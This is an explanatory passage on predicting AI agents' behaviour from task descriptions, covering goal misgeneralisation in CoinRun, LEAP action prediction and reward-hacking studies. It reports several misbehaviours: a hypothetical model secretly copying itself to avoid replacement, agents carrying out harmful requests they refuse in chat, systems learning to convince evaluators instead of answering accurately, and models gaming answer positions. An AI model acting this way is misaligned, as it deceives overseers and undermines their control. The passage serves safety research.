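In the other two grids, the agent earned the large reward at the goal only if it had already visited two special cells in the right order, and the description omitted this requirement. Neither PromptPO nor the standard algorithms found a near-optimal policy. Once the researchers added the requirement to the description, PromptPO found one. A description that omits a single fact can therefore fail to predict what a successful agent does.

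In a maze task, the model reproduced a layout that was in public documentation but not in the prompt, apparently from memory, so the researchers replaced the maze with a new one. In a prediction test, a memorised solution could similarly make an observer seem better at reasoning from the description than it is.

PromptPO's results show what returns the programs earn, not whether they choose the same actions as trained agents. In all the robotics tasks, the model wrote a proportional controller, a rule that pushes harder the further something is from its target. A trained neural network could earn the same return with quite different movements. To test the hypothesis directly, an experimenter could run the model's program on the states that trained agents visit and count how often it chooses the same action as the agent.

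*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024), an older study, reported less favourable results for language models. GPT-4o chose actions itself, using a task description, the history of the episode and example solutions. It did well on web pages but poorly at the word game Wordle, the dungeon game NetHack and controlling a robot arm.

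To find out why, the researchers showed the model a real next observation alongside a random one and asked which would follow from a given action. It did relatively poorly, which suggests that it didn't understand the effects of its actions. But other language models in the study could judge which of two situations was closer to the goal, and did so well enough for the researchers to train successful agents on those judgements. A language model may therefore be able to predict where a good agent will end up even if it can't predict the agent's next move.

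PromptPO later succeeded on robot-arm tasks from the same collection, Meta-World. It used a newer model, wrote complete programs and received feedback from the environment, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences explains its success.

### Predicting a language model agent's next action

*LEAP* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) predicts an agent's actions to make the agent faster. A large language model can take a long time to reason about each step, so *LEAP* uses a small model to predict the next few actions. The large model checks these predictions in parallel, and the agent keeps the ones that match what the large model would have done.

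The small model receives the instruction, the available tools, and all previous actions and results. Xu and colleagues also train it on records of the large model's actions. It therefore has far more information than an observer with only a task description. A prediction counts as correct only if both the tool and its settings are right.

The table shows how often a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted the next action of Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. The last column shows how often Qwen3-32B made the same choice when the researchers ran it again on the same situation.

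| Benchmark | Small model, untrained | Small model, trained | Large model, run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAGI (planning) | 13% | 75% | 97% |
| TaskBench (planning) | 25% | 75% | 97% |
| τ²-bench (telecom support) | 8% | 64% | 65% |
| BFCL (software functions) | 2% | 67% | 92% |

The last column is a practical ceiling on prediction. The trained model scores lowest on τ²-bench but is almost at the ceiling there, because the large model often makes a different choice the second time. When the large model handles several requests together, tiny numerical differences can change a long chain of reasoning and the resulting decision. On the other three benchmarks, the trained model is 22 to 25 points below the ceiling, so a better observer could improve on it.

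The untrained model was given the same description and history but was rarely right, so access to information isn't enough if the observer can't use it. The large model's size wasn't enough either. With its reasoning switched off, it chose the same action as it did with reasoning only 42.5% of the time on τ²-bench. The small trained model predicted that action more often.

Xu and colleagues also trained a version of the small model on the benchmarks' correct answers instead of the large model's actions. This version agreed with the large model less, at 70% instead of 75% on TaskBench and 51% instead of 67% on BFCL. The correct answers were therefore less useful for predicting the large model than examples of its own actions. This counts against the hypothesis, but not decisively, because the two versions also learned from different situations.

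An observer may need less of this specific knowledge to predict more capable agents. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), an observer inferred a model's beliefs from some of its decisions, then used those beliefs to predict other decisions. The strongest models came close to following a simple rule of acting when their inferred belief passed a threshold. For weaker models, the observer's predictions were significantly less accurate under new kinds of instructions or in new subject areas. The researchers conclude that capable models behave more coherently across settings. The observer still needed some record of a model's behaviour to infer its beliefs.

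### Asking the model what it would do

Many safety tests describe a situation to the language model inside an agent and ask how it would act. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answers are unlikely to represent what an agent built on the same model would do.

Such tests assume that an agent with tools and a harness would act as the answers indicate, and that behaviour in the described situations carries over to the many others an agent may meet. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give four reasons to doubt the first assumption: an agent receives different inputs, can take different actions, interacts with its environment over many steps, and processes information differently because the harness adds memory and planning.

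In one of their examples, the model reads that a company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then has to answer yes or no to whether it will. A real agent would come across the news in an email, among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy. It would have to notice that the email mattered, think of copying itself without being prompted, and carry out the steps.

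They also cite experiments in which models usually refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out as agents. This is their most relevant evidence, because the same model behaved differently in the two roles. Other evidence is about ability. In one experiment, a harness that organised the model's reasoning raised its success rate on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. This shows that a harness can greatly improve a model's performance, but not that a model would wrongly predict its own choices.

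They also argue that language models often change their answers when someone rewords a question. If two descriptions of the same situation get different answers, at least one answer must be wrong about what the model would do. But Hayler and colleagues found that rewording a game could change what agents did in it. Each answer could therefore be right for its own wording, if the agent received the situation in those words.

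Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary and the question is still open. Their criticism doesn't rule out prediction by an outside observer, who could have a full account of the agent's tools, memory and harness. But it is a reason to show the observer the raw messages the agent will receive instead of a neat summary, and to check every prediction against what the agent does.

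### When a description is enough

A task description should be enough to predict an agent's actions in the 3-by-3 grid with extra penalties on the centre and one corner. The observer can compare the six shortest routes and find that the best is down, down, right, right. An agent that has learned the task well will follow that route.

*The action gap has to be large compared with the agents' errors.* The gap on this route is smallest at the start, so a prediction is most likely to fail there.

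*There should be few ties.* Without the extra costs, the observer could only guess among the six shortest routes.

*The observer has to understand the dynamics.* Anyone can work out where a move leads on a small grid. But in Acrobot, the 2024 models could hardly ever predict the next state, so even a complete description was of limited use to them. An observer that can run a simulator or compute the optimal policy doesn't need to have seen the task before.

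The description has to state the reward the agent received in training, not what the designer wanted. If it leaves out the corner penalty, the two edge routes look equally good, and the observer has an even chance of naming the wrong one.

*The agent has to be well trained.* Early in training, an agent may still walk into walls, and knowing the optimal policy is little help in predicting which ones. Even after training, the observer's predictions are most reliable for states on the agent's usual route.

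## Checking whether a prediction holds in new conditions

In the plain 3-by-3 grid, 256 deterministic policies follow the same best route and differ only in the four cells off it. If an agent has practised only that route, its experience doesn't favour any of these policies over the others.

A neural network extends what it has learned to unfamiliar states in a way that depends on its architecture, its learning algorithm and sometimes its seed, none of which appear in a task description. Two agents can therefore act the same way in every state they encountered in training and still act differently when conditions change.

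### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

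This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the agent keeps its skills in the new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. An agent that gets stuck has a *capability* failure instead. The difference matters because an observer who knows that an agent competently moves to the right can easily predict what it will do.

Langosco and colleagues compare how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it were following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid, one agent headed for the goal's old position, and its path was about eight million times more probable if it was pursuing a goal. Another agent got stuck when its starting point moved, and its path was more probable if it was following an arbitrary rule.

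The share of coins collected can hide the problem, because the coin often lies on the agent's way. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way still got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent could have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also found that two parts of a single agent had learned different goals. The critic, the network that estimates values, gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The actor, which chooses the agent's actions, had learned to go right rather than to be at the wall, even though it had learned from the same rewards in the same levels as the critic.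 An observer who used the critic's values to predict the agent would have expected it to stop at the wall.

More varied training helps. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to go for it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the last 20% of each level, and the agent could then get the coin wherever it was placed.

### How high scores let the wrong goal through

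*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why including a few unusual levels in training may not stop an agent from learning a substitute goal, such as "go right". In the paper, a level is *distinguishing* if an agent can lose reward there by pursuing the substitute. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the substitute loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. An experimenter who tolerates an average shortfall of α or more would therefore accept this agent.

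In CoinRun the shortfall would be even smaller. If the coin is out of place in 2% of levels and an agent that ignores it still picks it up in 55.5% of them, the agent misses only about 0.9% of all coins. It would easily pass a test that allows a 5% shortfall. Yet moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to change what most of Langosco's agents did. An agent can therefore score highly with the wrong goal, but whether it learns that goal depends on the training.

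Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured this with a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. With standard training, the mouse pursued the substitute goal until the share of training levels that distinguish it from the intended goal reached about 10% in two of the mazes and about 1% in the third. They also tried methods that keep choosing the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. If the agent learned to get within ε of the best possible return on levels chosen this way, it would also be within ε on any mix of the available levels.

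Practical versions of these methods usually did better than standard training. One exception was a maze where the mouse had to collect keys to open chests and earned a reward only for the chests. The most flexible method did worse than standard training in this maze when it had to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own past scores. So the training method, which is part of the design, can determine what an agent does in new conditions even if there is no difference on the usual levels.

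### The same training, but different preferences

The CoinRun agents at least failed in the same way. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently because they responded more to colour than to shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze to find out why. They started with 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before. But when the line was green, many chose the line while others still chose the gem. Most agents remained competent, so poor navigation doesn't explain the split.

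The likely reason is that the agents receive an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow shows up in both red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find the yellow line through either channel, and nothing in training favours one over the other. On a black background, a green line looks exactly like the yellow line in the green channel but is invisible in the red one. Given a choice between a red line and a green line on black, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

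This is strong evidence against assuming that agreement carries over to new conditions. The agents had the same design, task and reward, yet an observer who knew all three could not have predicted which line a given agent would choose. An agent's preference between the red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the gem to the red line, so the channels don't explain everything.

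Experiments with few training runs can easily miss rare exceptions. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. An experimenter who trained only ten agents would have about a 2% chance of getting one like it.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) frames this as the problem of using an agent's training pipeline to predict what it will do in an environment it has never seen. The study covers more than 100 pipelines, each tested in over 250 new environments. The observer here knows how the agent learned, which is information the observer in the Rational Agent Hypothesis doesn't have.

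### What past behaviour can rule out

Watching an agent in training gives an observer some information about what it will do elsewhere. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much. They assume that the agent behaves as if it had a model of what causes what, and chooses the decision with the best expected outcome according to that model. They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its model gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision in the training environment. The observer knows these probabilities and the outcome the agent is trying to achieve, but can't see the model.

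In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Blood pressure also affects recovery, and 40% of patients have a blood pressure we'll call level 1. Among those patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The system then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at level 1, so treatment 1 seems the obvious choice.

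But the other 60% of patients may differ in ways that nobody recorded, such as fitness, and the system has never seen what happens when a drug changes their blood pressure. Its model could imply that all of them would recover or that none would. For treatment 1, it could therefore expect a recovery rate anywhere from 0.4 to 1. For treatment 0, the range is 0.2 to 0.8. The advantage it sees in treatment 1 could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 or as high as 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. In general, the lower limit is

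P₁(z, Y = 1) + P₀(z, Y = 0) − 1

Here P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities observed in training under each treatment, z is the blood pressure the drug sets, and Y is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise.

Because the range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct a model that fits all the training data but implies that treatment 0 would help 80% of the new patients and treatment 1 only 40%. In the true environment, treatment 0 helps 20% and treatment 1 helps 80%. Two systems could therefore both learn the training environment perfectly and then choose opposite treatments.

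The range is narrower if the new condition was common in training. In the table, the success rates at level 1 stay the same while the share of training patients with the new condition varies. The 40% row is the published example, and the other rows use the same formula.

| Training patients at level 1 | Advantage the system may see in treatment 1 | Can the observer rule out treatment 0? |
|---|---|---|
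| 0% | −1 to 1 | No |
| 40% | −0.4 to 0.8 | No |
| 70% | 0.05 to 0.65 | Yes |
| 90% | 0.35 to 0.55 | Yes |
| 100% | exactly 0.5 | Yes |

With these success rates, the observer can predict the choice if more than two-thirds of training patients were at level 1. This limit is the best possible with the same information. Watching the system in several environments or knowing more about the causes involved can narrow the range.

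In other cases, the observer can predict less. If the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed but not how, the range is −1 to 1, no matter how much training data there is. If its beliefs about the training environment can be off by up to 0.1 in total variation (a measure of the distance between two distributions), the lower limit in the example falls from −0.4 to −0.55.

The observer can predict even less without knowing the agent's goal. If the system pursues its own measure of health, and the observer knows only that this measure is good in at least 90% of the cases where the patient recovers, the lower limit is 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64. This limit can never rise above zero, because it subtracts 1 from a product of two probabilities, so the observer can't use it to rule out a treatment even if every training patient was at level 1.

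All these limits describe the worst case, since they allow any model that fits the data. Real agents probably generalise in a narrower range of ways, and an observer who knew those ways could predict their behaviour more accurately. But the observer would have to find them by studying how agents of that design learn.

### Measuring the cost of a change

Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measure how much an agent's choices cost it after a change. They call an action *perfectly rational* if it has the highest true value in the environment where the agent now operates. The loss from taking action a instead of a perfectly rational action a° is

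Q†(s, a°) − Q†(s, a)

where Q† is the optimal action value in the new environment. This standard ignores what the agent could have known. An agent that had no chance to learn about the change still counts as irrational if its action is no longer the best one. Tied actions all have zero loss, so two perfectly rational agents can still behave differently.

An agent's *risk* is the sum of its losses over an episode, and the *rational risk gap* is its risk in deployment minus its risk in training. Suppose random moves during training make it best to stay one row further from the cliff than the shortest route does. An agent that learns this perfectly has no loss in training. Deployment has no random moves, so the agent's route takes 15 steps when 13 would do, and both its risk there and the gap are 2. A gap of zero doesn't show that an agent is rational, because an agent that has a risk of 50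 in both environments also has a gap of zero.

Qian and colleagues prove that the gap is at most twice the sum of an *extrinsic* part, which comes from the changed environment, and an *intrinsic* part, which comes from the algorithm. For episodes of H steps, the extrinsic part is at most

L · H · W(starts) + L · (K + 1) · H² · W(transitions)

The two W terms are Wasserstein distances between training and deployment, one for the starting states and one for the effects of actions. L limits how sharply values change between similar states, and K limits how quickly a change in the effects of actions shifts the states the agent reaches. Doubling the length of an episode can quadruple the harm from changes in the effects of actions but only double the harm from changes in the starting states.

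The limit on the intrinsic part grows with the flexibility of the value functions the agent can learn, and one of its terms shrinks with more training episodes. These limits are too loose to predict a particular agent's loss. With 100-step episodes, 5,000 training episodes and 95% confidence, the term that shrinks is still about 900, although rewards are at most 1 per step, or 100 per episode.

The researchers trained DQN agents on the cliff task and on Taxi, where the agent picks up a passenger and drops them off. The environment replaced 10% of the agent's actions with random ones during training and none in deployment. The table compares results, averaged over five runs, for ordinary DQN and a version that discourages large network weights.

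| | Taxi: gap | Taxi: reward | Cliff: gap | Cliff: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 35.3 | −42.8 | 206.7 | −96.3 |
| DQN with a penalty on large weights | 15.1 | −16.2 | 150.1 | −43.2 |

The evidence is clearer for the cliff task than for Taxi, where the gap for ordinary DQN had a standard deviation of 22.9 across runs. The strength of the penalty also mattered, as the gap on the cliff task hardly changed at two of the five strengths tested. A change in design can affect how well an agent copes with new conditions, but the agents with smaller gaps also earned much more reward, so the comparison doesn't show how equally well-trained agents would differ.

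The researchers then varied the share of random actions in training from 0% to 70%, and the gap grew as the share increased. They attribute this to the larger difference between training and deployment. The gap may also have grown because the agents learned less well, since it is harder for an agent to learn what its actions do when the environment often replaces them.

### When training rewarded something else

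A prediction can also fail because the task description states the intended goal but training rewarded something else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this *goal misspecification*. It cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. An observer who relied on the description "answer the questions correctly" would have wrongly predicted that accuracy would improve.

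*Specification gaming* is another name for reward hacking, which the litter-collecting robot illustrated earlier. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) studied a simple case with language models from several families. The models trained on accurately labelled multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. They learned to choose answers by position instead of content, and they also did this on data they had never trained on. Further training on unbiased questions reversed the change, though unevenly.

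Suppose ten such models always choose A, and the experimenter shuffles each question's four options so that the correct one is equally likely to be in any position. The models agree on every question. An observer who expects them to choose the correct answer is right only 25% of the time, while one who knows how the training questions were arranged is always right. Convergence and narrowness both hold, but the observer can't reliably predict the models' choices from the stated task. Training more models of the same kind would only make the experimenter more confident that they agree.

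The study likens its case to CoinRun, and the case does lie near the border between misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by how well the agent scores on the reward as written. In misspecification, the agent behaves in an unintended way but still scores highly, whereas in goal misgeneralisation it scores poorly in the new conditions. The models that choose A could fit either description, depending on what one takes the reward to be. If it was "choose A", they still score perfectly after the shuffle, but if it was "choose the correct answer", they now score 25%. Both rewards fit the training data, so an experimenter has to look at how the program calculated the reward, and even that may not settle what it would have rewarded in a case that never arose.

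### Would more capable agents become more rational?

These failures may fade as agents improve. David Krueger, later a co-author of the CoinRun study, discusses a similar idea in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*. According to the *convergent rationality thesis*, capable enough systems under enough pressure to perform well become more rational, even if their designers didn't ask for it.

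Krueger's example is a classifier that could reach perfect accuracy by changing the test data so that every item belonged to one class. A rational agent whose only goal was accuracy would do this if it could. In Krueger's experience, ordinary classifiers don't, even when they can. A strong version of the thesis predicts that a sufficiently capable classifier would start changing the data.

Krueger suspects this strong version is wrong. Designers can build agents that ignore the future or rely on a fixed, flawed picture of the world, and more computing power may not remove such limits. Krueger gives most weight to *inner optimisers* as an argument for the thesis. If a task is complex enough, the simplest solution training can find may itself be a process that searches for ways to reach a goal.

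A commenter adds an argument from self-improvement, using the example of an agent that is rational except that its programmers have made it permanently certain that 51 (3 × 17) is prime. If the agent builds a successor, it has no reason to build in this belief, because it expects any competent reasoner to work out that 51 is prime. The successor would then discover the mistake. But the original agent was already almost fully rational and could redesign itself, so we can learn little from the example about a policy that only reacts to what it sees.

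Another commenter objects that some flaws would survive. For example, an agent that cares only about the next hour might create a successor that cares only about the first hour after its own creation. Krueger agrees that some irrationality would remain, but doubts that an agent with no concern for the future would build a successor.

Several participants expect rational agents mainly because people will build them, since agents that pursue goals are useful. One of them argues that the thesis holds only for systems designed to pursue goals, and gives Google Maps as an example of a useful system that isn't. Krueger agrees that deliberate design is the larger source of risk but treats it as a separate issue. Even an agent built to pursue a goal might never consider certain strategies, and Krueger thinks nobody yet knows whether making agents more capable would change that.

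One participant argues that anyone who relies on the thesis being false needs strong evidence, because even a 1% chance that it is true would have most of the same practical consequences. Krueger broadly agrees, but would still put effort into making risky approaches safer instead of looking only for solutions that inspire high confidence.

The thesis would support the Rational Agent Hypothesis in one respect, because differently built agents would become more alike if capable agents overcame the limits of their designs. Krueger and a commenter both recall an agent without lasting memory that stored information in its surroundings. In the commenter's version, it did this through the position of its arms. Neither could find the source, but if agents can do this, an agent built without lasting memory may behave more like one with it than an observer would expect.

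The thesis would not make the prediction in CoinRun correct, though, because it concerns how well an agent pursues its goal, and the CoinRun agents were already very competent at moving right. One participant similarly sees no general force that pushes a system's goals in any particular direction. Greater rationality could even make an agent harder to predict, if the best way to raise its score is one an observer may not have considered, such as changing the test data.

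### Where to test first

In most situations in a new environment, several goals lead to the same action, so a prediction can be correct even if it assumes the wrong goal. The following procedure is meant to find situations where these goals lead to different actions.

1. List everything that has changed: the starting states, the layout, the effects of actions, the appearance of objects, the reward, and what the agent can see or remember. For an agent built on a language model, include the prompt and the tools. If part of the change is unknown, don't rely on the agent's past behaviour to rule anything out.
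2. Estimate how often each new condition came up in training. The rarer it was, the less the agent's record reveals about it.
3. Write down the candidate goals. Start with the intended goal and the reward as the program calculated it, then add whatever always accompanied the reward in training. This could be a place, a colour, the position of an answer or an intermediate step such as collecting keys.
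4. Work out the best action under each goal in the new environment, and find the states where the goals call for different actions. Give priority to those with a large action gap under every goal, because a small error in an agent's values is then unlikely to explain its choice.
5. Build tests around those states. Moving the coin to a random place is a weak test, since an agent that ignores it still gets it more than half the time. Detecting a difference as small as the one between 59.13% and 55.50% reliably would take about 3,000 levels per agent. If the agent instead starts in the middle with the coin on its left, its first few moves are enough to separate "get the coin" from "go right".
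6. Have the observer commit to a prediction and name the goal behind it. Then run several seeds of each design from the same starting states, along with a baseline agent that can't see the target.
7. Compare the agents with each other before comparing them with the prediction. If they agree but the prediction is wrong, check what training actually rewarded and which other goals would have earned the same reward. If they competently pursue different goals, training probably left the choice open, and the observer needs to know more about each agent. If they get stuck or act almost at random, the test has found a limit to their skills and can't show which goal they learned.
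8. Test ordinary states last. Success there shows that the agent still works, but it can't make up for a failed prediction in the states where the goals differ.
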